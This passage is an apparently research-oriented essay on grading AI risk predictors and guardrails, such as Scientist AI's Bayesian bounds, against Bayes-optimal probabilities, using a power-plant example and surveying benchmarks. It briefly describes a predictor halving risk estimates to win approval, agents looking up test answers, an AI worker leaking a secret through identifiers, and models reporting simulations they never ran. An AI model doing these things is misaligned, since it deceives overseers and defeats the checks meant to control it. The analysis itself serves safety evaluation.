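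The testbed is good evidence that the true-frequency reference works when nobody can calculate the posterior. Langevin sampling, which would reach the exact posterior with unlimited computation, ranked first even though the researchers never calculated the posterior. But the testbed gives little evidence about catastrophes. Its test inputs came from the same distribution as its training inputs, so it had no held-out pathway, and most of the methods used networks much like the ones that generated the data.

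### Several storms at one plant

The plants have the same structure as the coins. A model that assigns every plant a 0.1% risk (the constant-risk model) treats them like the fair coin, while one that averages over the two kinds of wiring (the wiring model) treats them like the trick coin. The gap between their answers depends on the number of storm runs:

| Question about one plant | Constant-risk model | Wiring model |
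|---|---|---|
| Explosion in one storm run | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Explosions in both of two storm runs | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
| At least one explosion in 100 storm runs | 9.5% | 2.0% |

The wiring model gives a higher probability than the constant-risk model to two explosions in two runs, but a lower one to any explosion in 100 runs. For 1,000 plants that each go through 100 storms, both models predict an average of 100 explosions in total. Under the constant-risk model, these would occur at about 95 different plants. Under the wiring model, they would occur at about 20, with an average of five explosions each. An operator who believes the constant-risk model would spread safety measures thinly over every plant, although inspecting the wiring would find the few that need them.

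The question about two runs also shows how a model's estimate would change after a disaster. Dividing the model's answer for two explosions by its answer for one gives the probability of a second explosion after the first. This is still 0.001 for the constant-risk model, but 0.05 for the wiring model. With a threshold of 0.005, a guardrail using the wiring model would shut the plant down after an explosion, while one using the constant-risk model would let the plant operate in the next storm.

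If a model's probabilities are consistent, its probability of two explosions equals the square of its single-run answer plus the variance of the true frequency under the model's distribution. For the wiring model, this variance is 0.00005 − 0.000001 = 0.000049, which is also the floor on the Brier divergence. For the constant-risk model, it is zero. The answers to the two questions together therefore show how uncertain a model is about which kind of plant it faces.

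These questions are about several outcomes from the same world, which differs slightly from the testbed's ten labels for ten different inputs. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) draws this distinction and uses two outcomes for the same input, which is closer to the case of two storms at one plant.

Reference answers for these questions take almost no extra work to compute. If storm runs at a given plant are independent, the true frequency of two explosions is p², and the true frequency of at least one in 100 runs is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At a plant with a shared line, these are 0.25% and about 99.4%. At a plant with separate lines, both are zero.

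However, how well the score separates the two models depends on the number of runs in the question. With two runs, their average Brier divergences differ by only about 2 in a billion, which is too little to be much use. With 100 runs, the constant-risk model averages 0.0250 and the wiring model 0.0194. A test should therefore ask both about a single run and about enough runs of the same world to make a dangerous plant detectable.

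## What speaks for scoring against the Bayes-optimal probability?

Suppose a plant explodes in a storm, and a regulator wants to know whether the predictor should have given a higher probability. The fair-weather records contained a clue, two pumps slowing down at the same moment, so the Bayes-optimal probability was about 0.0085. A predictor that answered 0.0085 had made the best use of its data, while one that answered 0.001 had overlooked the clue. Comparing the answers with the true frequency at this plant, 0.05, would show the regulator only that both were too low.

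At most plants with the clue, scoring against the true frequency favors the worse reasoner. Of the 59 such plants in every 1,000, 49 have separate lines and a true frequency of zero. At each of those 49, the model that overlooked the clue has a Brier divergence of 1 millionth, while the model that used it has 72 millionths. The better reasoner scores better only on average under this scoring. Against the Bayes-optimal probability, it has a divergence of zero at all 59 plants, and the other model has 56 millionths at each.

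Scoring against the Bayes-optimal probability therefore separates good reasoning from luck, even for a single answer in a single world. A perfect score is also possible because the reference reflects only what the data could support, so the lowest achievable average divergence is zero. If a model's average divergence from the true frequency is 60 millionths, however, its developer must work out the lowest achievable average before they can tell how much of that divergence better reasoning would remove.

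Scientist AI's predictor is also meant to approximate the Bayes-optimal probability. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers depend on its prior, its data and the kinds of model it can consider, and not on the effects of its answers. A predictor that halved its risk estimates to get more actions approved would fail this standard. It would give about 0.004 at a plant with the clue, and an experimenter who knew the Bayes-optimal probability would see the gap at the first plant. The halved estimate would score better than the unhalved one at 49 of the 59 plants if both were scored against the true frequency.

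### Grading answers one case at a time

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) grades language models on individual cases in this way. The model reads a short memo about a simulated research paper, a company's debts or a possible leak by an AI worker, and gives the probability of one outcome. The memo omits some of the facts that determine the outcome, and Dai and colleagues average over everything it leaves out to get the exact reference answer.

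In the leak cases, the AI worker files reports under 16-letter identifiers that it makes up. Half the time, it leaks a secret letter by writing it at a particular position in the identifier. Suppose an auditor knows that the secret is one of eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of the eight. If the worker leaked the secret, this was certain to happen. If it didn't, the letter is random and had an 8/26 chance of being one of the eight. Since the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the odds of a leak are 26 to 8, a probability of 26/34, or 0.765. The memo doesn't support an answer of 1 or 0, though someone who could see everything would give one of the two.

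Dai and colleagues also had AI agents write prediction programs, and gave some agents access to the test answers. Those agents could get every recorded outcome right, often by looking it up. The researchers then graded the same predictions against the exact probabilities. If the committee rejected a paper that had an 86% chance of acceptance, a prediction of "rejected" earned 0.14 instead of 1. On this measure, the agents with access to the answers did worse on average than the best predictor that had only the memos.

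The reference in ProbabilityBench isn't quite Bayes-optimal for the models being graded, because it assumes knowledge of the rules that generate the outcomes, while the models in the main comparison saw only 25 example cases. Even a model that reasoned perfectly from those examples would miss the reference, because it would have to average over all the rules that fit them. The benchmark can still reveal bad reasoning. On the research papers, the average divergence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 to 0.411 nats as the number of examples went from zero to 50. A lack of information can't explain this increase, since more data should improve an ideal reasoner's answers on average.

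Knowing the posterior also helps explain bad decisions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases and asked for a probability and, separately, for a decision with stated losses. They could then split the loss from each bad decision into the part due to a wrong probability and the part due to a choice that didn't fit the stated probability. A guardrail can fail in either way. On harder problems, models that were perfect on easy ones lost mostly because their probabilities were wrong, while GPT-5.5 without reasoning often chose actions that didn't fit its own probabilities.

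Some of the models' apparent errors may have been differences in assumptions. In the benchmark, the outcome depended on how many features a case had, but nobody told the models this. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the right answers by treating each combination of features separately, the models' losses fell. A gap between a model's answer and the Bayes-optimal probability therefore indicates bad reasoning only if the model should have shared the experimenter's prior.

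### Bayesian wind tunnels

The most precise comparisons so far come from small networks trained on artificial tasks. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduced "Bayesian wind tunnels", prediction tasks with an exact posterior at every step and far too many possible worlds for a network to memorize. The study compared four types of network but focused on small transformers (under 3 million parameters), the type behind today's language models.

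In the first task, each world is one of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ one-to-one mappings between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. After 18 pairs, two outputs remain, and the Bayes-optimal answer is 50% for each. The true mapping gives one of them 100%, so scoring against it would favor a network that guessed and happened to be right over one that gave the 50% supported by the evidence.

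The second task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. The network receives the rules of a new process each time and must track the probability of each of the five hidden states. In a third task, the network makes predictions from six noisy observations of a linear relationship. A fourth task tests whether the network can look up a stored pair, and involves no uncertainty once the network has read the pairs.

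Agarwal and colleagues mainly compared the entropy of the network's prediction with the entropy of the exact one. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average error of 0.003 bits on the mappings, and one with 2.68 million had an error of 0.000075 bits on the hidden states. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.) Networks of the same size without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares different parts of its input, had errors of 1.85 bits on the mappings and about 0.4 bits on the hidden states. When the hidden-state sequences were two and a half times as long as those in training, the transformer's error rose to 0.029 bits.

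A model can match the Bayes-optimal entropy and still give a different probability, since 0.001 and 0.999 have the same entropy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averaged 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the mapping task and 0.0001 nats for the hidden states. On the linear relationships, a smaller transformer reached 0.034 nats. These results suggest that trained networks can come close to the Bayes-optimal probability, at least on tasks like these.

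### Choosing between kinds of rule

A model has an easier task when the hidden Markov model's rules are known than when it must work out how a plant is wired. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026) added uncertainty about the kind of rule.

In their first experiment, each world is a one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15. With probability one half it is a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15. Otherwise, the generator draws it from all possible one-to-one mappings. There are 16 rotations, so the first pair has a probability of 1/16 if the world is a rotation, and it fixes every later pair. If the generator drew from all mappings, the first pair also has a probability of 1/16, but the second has 1/15 and the third 1/14. After k pairs that fit a rotation, the odds in favor of a rotation are therefore:

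- k = 1: 1 to 1, a posterior of 0.5
- k = 2: 15 to 1, a posterior of 15/16, or 0.938
- k = 3: 15 × 14 = 210 to 1, a posterior of 210/211, or 0.995

A single pair that breaks the pattern reduces the posterior to zero, much as a single explosion in a storm would prove that a plant has a shared line.

The networks did best on a different structure, in which the mapping swaps symbols in pairs, so that if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters matched the entropy of the exact prediction to about 0.01 bits, even when the symbols had new, arbitrary names in each sequence.

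Rotations were harder. The error was 0.12 bits with ordinary numbers, but 1.28 bits when each sequence relabelled the numbers and began with a key to their order. A model 112 times larger, with 316 million parameters, still had an error of 1.17 bits. Changing the meanings from one sequence to the next seems to have caused the failure, because a network with arbitrary but fixed labels had an error of only 0.009 bits. Another network learned to read the key perfectly, but one that had to read the key and then add got only 18.6% of answers right, compared with 6.25% by chance.

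The failing networks had learned to rule out outputs that had already appeared, but not to recognize a rotation. After three pairs that fit a rotation, such a network spreads its probability over the 13 remaining outputs. The exact posterior gives the rotation's next output 99.6%, so this spread is a mistake, even if it looks cautious. A model that gives 0.001 for every plant, with or without the clue, makes the same kind of mistake.

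Dalal and colleagues also tested five general language models on the pair-swapping task. The models' predictions moved in the right direction as evidence came in, but GPT-4o's error was 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small transformer. This comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate the language models' probabilities from their top five options or from 20 samples, and because the small transformer had trained on exactly this task. The five models also date from 2024 and 2025.

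### Training on a Bayesian model's answers

Some researchers have used the Bayes-optimal answer to train models as well as to grade them. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to simulated users with hidden preferences. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. An exact Bayesian model, which kept a posterior over all 624 possible users, picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

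Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models, one on the flights the users wanted and the other on the Bayesian model's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct choices after the last round. The training did not include the hotel and shopping tasks.

| Language model | Training answers | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
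|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | True choices | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian model's guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | True choices | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian model's guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | True choices | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian model's guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

Training on the Bayesian model's guesses worked better in every case than training on the user's true choices. In the first round, nobody could know what the user wanted, so a model trained on the true choice is given an answer that its evidence doesn't support. The Bayesian model's guess shows what to conclude from the evidence so far.

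*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examined the internals of the same models. Gemma agreed with the Bayesian model on 84% of recommendations after training on its guesses, and on 69% after training on true choices. The version trained on guesses also made more reasonable mistakes. When it chose wrongly, it gave the Bayesian model's last-ranked option an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the other version.

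Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each version's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and applied the exact decision rule to them. This raised agreement by only 2 percentage points for the version trained on Bayesian guesses but by 9 for the other, which had evidently not made full use of its beliefs. They conclude that the first version is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, though not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

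These results support the Bayes-optimal answer as a training target, but they are weaker evidence that it should be the grading standard. Qiu and colleagues counted correct choices, so the models trained on Bayesian guesses did better on a test scored against the truth. Given unlimited data, training on outcomes under log loss also leads to the posterior prediction. The Bayesian guesses may therefore have helped because models learn more from them when examples are limited, here to ten conversations per simulated user.

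A model can also learn well from an inexact teacher, but an error in a reference answer causes an error in the score. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a language model to imitate an approximate Bayesian agent that asks questions and updates its beliefs. The model's success rate on a task about identifying hidden circuits rose from 0% to 93%. Making the agent's inference more accurate did not consistently improve the trained model. The skill did not transfer to a new kind of task, unlike the one that Qiu and colleagues taught.

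When 500 people replaced the simulated users in the flight experiment, the language models trained on the Bayesian model's guesses did better than the Bayesian model itself. The Bayesian model assumed that users always choose according to their preferences, and people often didn't. Scoring answers by their agreement with the Bayesian model would have counted some of the language models' improvements as errors.

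Better probabilities may not lead to better decisions either. Sun and colleagues rewarded models for stating probabilities close to the posterior, which improved the probabilities but not necessarily the decisions. When they rewarded good decisions instead, the decisions improved without a corresponding improvement in the probabilities. This matters less for a guardrail that applies a fixed threshold to the predictor's answer, because the predictor supplies only the probability.

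### Too coarse for catastrophes

None of these experiments involves rare events. In ProbabilityBench, the outcomes occur in 21% to 50% of cases. Sun and colleagues used posteriors between 0.02 and 0.98, and in the 20-symbol wind tunnel every output that remains possible has a probability of at least 1 in 20. The wind tunnels also have no held-out pathway, since the networks faced the same kinds of world in testing as in training.

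An error that is negligible in these tasks could be disastrous for a guardrail. In the mapping task, Agarwal and colleagues found a divergence below 0.01 nats at every position. Suppose a model came that close to the Bayes-optimal probability for the plants, 0.001. If it answered 0.0001, a tenfold underestimate, its Kullback–Leibler divergence would be only

0.001 ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 nats.

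The network's answer could fall to one in 60 million before the divergence reached 0.01 nats. Agarwal and colleagues computed the divergence in the reverse direction, from the network's answer to the exact one, which penalizes low answers even less. There, an answer of zero gives a divergence of only 0.001 nats.

Comparing entropies doesn't solve the problem. A probability of 0.001 has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, and a probability of 0.0001 has 0.0015 bits. The difference is 0.0099 bits, so a model that gives a tenth of the correct probability could match the exact prediction's entropy to within the 0.01 bits that Dalal and colleagues report.

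This weakness is in the measure of distance, and changing the reference answer wouldn't remove it. If a model answers 0.0001 when the Bayes-optimal probability is 0.001, an experimenter can compare the two and see that the model is wrong by a factor of ten, but the scoring rule has to penalize the model for it.

### What an exact posterior costs

An exact posterior requires weighing every world that could have produced the data. This is easy with 624 users. Each user has one of five attitudes to each of four features of a flight, which gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations. With eight features there would be about 390,000. For web shopping, where people can want almost anything, Qiu and colleagues found it too difficult to build a Bayesian model.

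Some much larger problems have shortcuts. The leak cases in ProbabilityBench have about 4 × 10²² possible identifiers, but only one letter matters, so the other letters cancel out. The mapping task is easy because all the remaining outputs are equally likely. Experimenters have to design such shortcuts into their worlds, and Dai and colleagues report that building and checking their three worlds took a lot of manual work.

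An exact calculation for a realistic plant would have few shortcuts. A plant with 40 components has 780 pairs that might share a power line, so more than 10²³⁴ wirings are possible. Without a shortcut, the calculation would have to cover them all.

The alternative is to approximate the posterior by sampling. An experimenter can draw many plants from the generator, keep those whose records match the training data, and average their true frequencies. About 59 plants in 1,000 will match if the records contain a single yes-or-no clue, but almost none will if the records are long.

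If the test worlds come from the generator, the plant that produced the training data is a random draw from the posterior, so its true frequency estimates the Bayes-optimal probability from a single sample. Without the clue, the variance of that estimate is 49 millionths. Averaging over 100 independent draws from the posterior would reduce it to 0.49 millionths. An experimenter who can draw some samples from the posterior but can't calculate the probability exactly can therefore get most of the benefit of the Bayes-optimal reference.

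Faster methods often have a systematic error, which is more harmful. Li and colleagues used variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. It measures closeness with the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes leaving out an unlikely possibility only slightly. Leaving out a wiring with a weight of 2% adds just −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats. If the family can't represent both kinds of wiring at once, the method will tend to drop the shared line. The reference answer is then zero, and a model that also answers zero gets a perfect score.

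Smaller errors can also distort the ranking of models. Suppose the approximate reference is too high by e. Under the Brier score, the difference between the divergences of two models that answer q₁ and q₂ then changes by

−2e(q₁ − q₂).

Random errors average out over many worlds, as they do with estimated true frequencies. But if the method consistently underestimates the danger, the term favors whichever model gives lower answers. For example, if the approximation gives the shared line a weight of 1% instead of 2%, the reference becomes 0.0005. A model that always answers 0 then scores the same as one that always gives the right answer, 0.001.

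Montcho and Filippone (2026), in *Predictive-Context LOO*, studied a related problem in comparing statistical models. They replaced exact predictions with approximations from a pretrained network and found that the comparison depends on the difference between the two models' approximation errors, because shared error cancels out. They also warn that the error in a log score may be large where the predicted density is small, which is a particular concern for catastrophes.

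An experimenter can check an approximation on small worlds where the exact answer is known, as Li and colleagues did with their agent. ProbabilityBench shows why such checks are necessary. Dai and colleagues used standard nearest-neighbor methods to estimate the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve, then compared the estimates with the exact value. Even with 4,000 samples, the estimated ranges often lay entirely above the exact value.

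## Whose prior counts, and what if it leaves the pathway out?

The Bayes-optimal probability of an explosion at a plant is 0.001 because the experimenter's generator gives 2% of plants a shared line. A model that gives a shared line a prior weight of 0.2% should answer 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001. That answer is exactly right under the model's own prior and ten times too low under the generator's. Before grading it, the experimenter has to pick one of these priors:

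- the generator's prior, from which the experimenter draws the worlds
- a declared prior, which the model's designers wrote down
- the model's own prior, meaning the unstated weights that a pretrained language model brings to the question

For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest declaring a prior in which a causal model's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description. If each extra bit halves the weight, a shared line gets 2% when its description is about 5.6 bits longer than that of separate lines, and 0.2% when it is about 9 bits longer. The language the designers choose for the descriptions can easily change this difference by a few bits. The shared line might even have the shorter description, since there is only one line to describe, and then the prior would exaggerate the danger.

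### What a wrong answer reveals

Suppose the fair-weather records also show two pumps slowing down at the same moment. This clue should multiply the odds of a shared line by ten, whatever the prior, so the right answer under the generator's prior rises to 0.0085.

| Model | Answer before the clue | Answer after the clue | Right answer after the clue, under the model's own prior |
|---|---|---|---|
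| 2% prior, correct inference | 0.001 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 |
| 0.2% prior, correct inference | 0.0001 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 2% prior, ignores the clue | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0085 |
| 0.2% prior, ignores the clue | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00098 |
| 0.2% prior, multiplies the odds by 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.00098 |

A model that starts with a low prior and updates correctly gives almost the same answer as one that starts with the correct prior and ignores the clue. Scoring against the generator's prior gives both models the same bad grade, and only a comparison with each model's own prior shows which one reasoned badly. The model in the last row looks nearly perfect under the generator's prior because its two errors cancel. With two independent clues of the same strength, it would give a shared line a probability of 95%, when the correct probability is 67%.

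A perfect score under the model's own prior doesn't make the model safe to use. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.005 would let every suspicious plant operate in storms if it relied on the answer of 0.00098.

A declared prior lets the experimenter separate error due to the choice of prior from error due to the model. Suppose the right answer is 0.001 under the generator's prior and 0.0005 under the declared one, and the model answers 0.0001. The designers' choice of prior accounts for a factor of two, and the model's failure to apply it accounts for a factor of five. The model may have failed because it inferred badly or because training never instilled the declared prior. Bengio and colleagues accept that an honest predictor can still be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a set of hypotheses that omits the truth.

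### Does a language model have a prior?

Nobody wrote down a prior for a pretrained language model, and the model may not have one. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a model's predictions match those of some prior combined with some likelihood if the probability it gives to a series of observations doesn't depend on their order. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models violated this condition.

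Filbry and colleagues also asked three language models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked about the events in separate conversations, the answers broke the laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An experimenter who asks for the prior in one conversation and the risk of an explosion in another may therefore be comparing answers based on different priors.

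Filbry and colleagues had models play 20 Questions, in which they tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can list the true probability of every answer for every animal, so the researchers took these probabilities from each model and calculated what that model should conclude. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' conclusions soon drifted from the calculated ones. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more coherently.

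Another way to find a model's prior is to decode it from the model's internal state. Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded fine-tuned models' beliefs in the flight experiment, and they changed the recommendations of the version trained on Bayesian guesses by injecting a different prior. But they trained the decoder on the exact Bayesian model's beliefs, and nobody has a comparable set of correct beliefs for real catastrophes.

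### Telling the model the prior, or letting it learn

Grading a model against the generator's prior is fair only if the model could have known that prior. The experimenter can state it in the prompt, as Filbry and colleagues did in ProteinWorld. In this set of invented worlds, a model classifies a protein from the results of experiments. The prompt gave the prior for eight classes of protein and every distribution linking the classes to the results. When the posterior had an exact formula, models that reasoned step by step came very close to it. When it required a simulation, models set up the problem correctly but sometimes reported output from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right posterior once it could run Python code.

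For the plants, such a prompt would have to mention that 2% of plants have a shared line and that a storm can knock it out. "Held out" would then mean only that the records contain no explosions. The test would show whether the model can do the calculation, but not whether it would have included the shared line unprompted.

Alternatively, the model can learn the prior from many training worlds. Language models can infer a generator's rules from its output, at least in simple cases. Balcells (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six language models with data from 40 hidden Markov models and could read the posterior over the hidden states from the language models' internal activity.

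A model needs to see many worlds to learn a rare feature. In a sample of 50 plants with known wiring, there is a 36% chance that none has a shared line. If none does, a model that uses the sample frequency as its estimate will give a shared line zero probability. A model that starts by treating every possible proportion of plants with shared lines as equally likely will give it 1/52, or 1.9%.

Hülskamp and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks that learn a prior from synthetic datasets. Their remaining errors occurred on a small share of inputs, plausibly those that were rare under the prior and so had little weight in training. Beyond about 10,000 training datasets, more data only slightly increased agreement between separately trained copies of a network. In one architecture, the share of predictions on which the copies disagreed fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Experimenters can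 use such disagreement to detect possible errors, but not errors that all the copies share.

If the training worlds include explosions caused by storms, the pathway is no longer held out. The experimenter can avoid this by teaching the parts of the pathway separately. Some training worlds might have two machines that fail together because they share a power supply, and others might have storms that bring down power lines, but none would have a storm that causes an explosion. The model could learn how common shared supplies are and how often storms cut a line, but it would have to combine the two itself. Only the combination is then held out, and the generator's prior is a fair standard. If the training worlds contain nothing about shared supplies or storms, the declared prior is a fairer standard, because the model had no way to learn the 2%.

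### Zero weight and missing hypotheses

Updating multiplies a hypothesis's weight, so a weight of zero stays at zero. A model that starts with a weight of 1 in 100,000 on a shared line becomes certain of it after one explosion, because separate lines never cause one. If the model starts with a weight of zero instead, all its remaining hypotheses give the explosion a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero and gives no answer.

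Bengio and colleagues therefore require Scientist AI's prior to give some weight to every causal model in its class, and they assume that at least one of those models is correct. They defend this assumption by allowing models to be described at any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. A predictor with limited computing power will evaluate far fewer models.

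More data may not make up for a missing hypothesis. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but the effect of having only wrong hypotheses generally does not. The posterior typically settles on whichever of those hypotheses is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Sometimes the forecaster's beliefs never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a forecaster who considers only two biased ones. Say these land heads 60% and 40% of the time. If 100 flips give 55 heads, the forecaster becomes 98% sure of the coin that favors heads. The chance that 100 flips will make the forecaster at least this sure of one of the wrong coins is 37%. If the flips continue forever, the forecaster will swing between near-certainty in one coin and in the other infinitely often.

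Some statisticians have changed the update rule to cope with this. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the set of weights Q that minimizes

average over Q of [−Σ ln P(xᵢ | hypothesis)] + KL(Q, prior),

where the xᵢ are the observations. This rewards hypotheses that predict well individually. Their version scores the combined prediction instead:

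−Σ ln [average over Q of P(xᵢ | hypothesis)] + KL(Q, prior).

Suppose we fit a model to storm records from many plants, and the model wrongly gives every plant the same risk. The ordinary posterior settles on a risk of 0.1%, as in the constant-risk model. If each observation is one plant's whole record of storms, the predictive version can predict better by putting 98% of the weight on a risk of zero and 2% on a risk of 5%, which matches the wiring model's predictions.

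McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, their method predicts better than the ordinary posterior whenever some mixture of the hypotheses predicts better than any one of them alone. If a mixture matches the truth exactly, the method gives the right predictions. Otherwise, its predictions aren't guaranteed to be calibrated.

The method doesn't help with a held-out pathway. Both kinds of wiring predict fair weather equally well, so fair-weather records give it nothing to improve on. It also can't give weight to a hypothesis that has zero prior weight, because the penalty for departing from the prior is then infinite. Generalized Bayesian inference methods instead replace or down-weight the likelihood, but *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) concludes that they are no panacea. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian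 Inference* (2026), which studies methods that build a posterior from a predictive model, shows that conclusions about the tails of a distribution, where catastrophes lie, are especially sensitive to errors in that model.

In a synthetic test, the generator's prior always includes the test worlds, so the experimenter can define the Bayes-optimal probability under that prior. If a declared prior excludes those worlds, the experimenter needs the generator's prior or the true frequency to measure how much error the omission causes.

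### A cautious upper bound

Designers who don't trust their prior enough to average over it could use an upper bound on the risk. The safest bound is the highest risk under any hypothesis, but almost every action is dangerous under some far-fetched one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues look for the highest risk only among plausible hypotheses. They assume that the set of hypotheses is countable and includes the true one, and that the prior gives the true one a weight above zero.

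Their simpler result assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two hypotheses predict the same distribution of data. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the risk under that hypothesis, picks the hypothesis with the largest product, and uses its risk as the bound. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the largest posterior weight, so another hypothesis can have the largest product only if its risk is at least as high. The bound therefore holds, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

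For the plants, the product is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 for a shared line and zero for separate lines, so the bound is 0.05. If storms also cause explosions in 0.2% of runs at plants with separate lines, the product for separate lines becomes 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00196. The guardrail then selects separate lines and reports a bound of 0.002, but the true risk at a plant with a shared line is 25 times that. More fair-weather data would never correct this, because both kinds of wiring predict the same fair-weather records. That violates the assumption that the hypotheses differ, as a held-out pathway often will.

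The more general result drops both assumptions. The designers choose an acceptable chance of failure, δ, and a cutoff, α. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk under any hypothesis it keeps. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true hypothesis),

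then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every step, however long the guardrail runs. This works because data produced by the true hypothesis seldom count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

With δ = 5% and a prior weight of 2%, α must be below 0.001. The shared-line hypothesis keeps its 2% weight in fair weather, so it stays in the set and the bound is 0.05, even if plants with separate lines carry a small risk of their own. With a prior weight of 0.2%, α would have to be below 0.0001, and with a prior weight of zero, no cutoff would work. Outside a simulation, nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so nobody can confirm that α is small enough.

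Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker bound that is easier to compute. It equals the largest product of posterior weight and risk, divided by δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For a plant with a shared line, the bound is 0.001/(0.05 × 0.02) = 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

With a threshold of 0.005, a guardrail that used the bound of 0.05 would stop all 1,000 plants from operating in storms, although 980 of them are safe. A guardrail that used the Bayes-optimal probability and the clue would stop only 59, but it would let half of the dangerous ones operate.

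### How to grade a bound

A proper scoring rule penalizes a cautious upper bound. The average Brier divergence from the true frequency is 50 times as large for the bound of 0.05 as for always answering 0.001, even though the bound holds at every plant and 0.001 is too low at every dangerous one. Training a model on such a score would lower its bounds to the Bayes-optimal probability.

The experimenter should instead check how often the bound holds and how loose it is. Whether it holds depends on the true frequency, so this check doesn't require agreement about the prior. The experimenter should check each kind of world separately, because the guarantee applies to every possible world and not just to the average. A "bound" of zero holds at 98% of plants, more than the promised 95%, but it fails at every plant where the true frequency is above zero.

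Suppose storm records start to arrive, and α is just below 0.001. After 59 storms without an explosion, a shared line drops out of the plausible set and the bound falls to zero. About 4.8% of plants with a shared line will get through 59 storms without an explosion, so the bound fails at those plants, which is just within the 5% allowed.

Bengio and colleagues checked both properties in an experiment with ten actions and 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, where a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005. With larger values, the bound held much more often than the theory guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. When a guardrail used the bound, a large α led to frequent deaths, while a very small one blocked almost every action.

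At dangerous plants, the experimenter can measure looseness by dividing the bound by the true frequency. Bounds of 1 and 0.05 both hold at every plant, but the bound of 1 is 20 times the true frequency at a plant with a shared line. At safe plants the true frequency is zero and the ratio is undefined, so counting how many of them the guardrail stops is more useful, and it stops all 980 with either bound.

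A guardrail this cautious may also prevent itself from learning, because it blocks every storm run, including the 59 uneventful ones that would clear a safe plant. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior to the agent.

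## Should small probabilities be scored with the log score or the Brier score?

Once the experimenter has chosen a reference answer, the scoring rule determines which wrong answers get the largest penalties. The table shows the penalties for various answers about a plant where the reference answer is 0.001.

| Answer | Error | Brier divergence (millionths) | Log divergence (thousandths of a nat) |
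|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | risk denied | 1 | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 10 times too low | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| 0.0005 | 2 times too low | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 2 times too high | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 10 times too high | 81 | 6.74 |
| 0.05 | 50 times too high | 2,401 | 46.3 |

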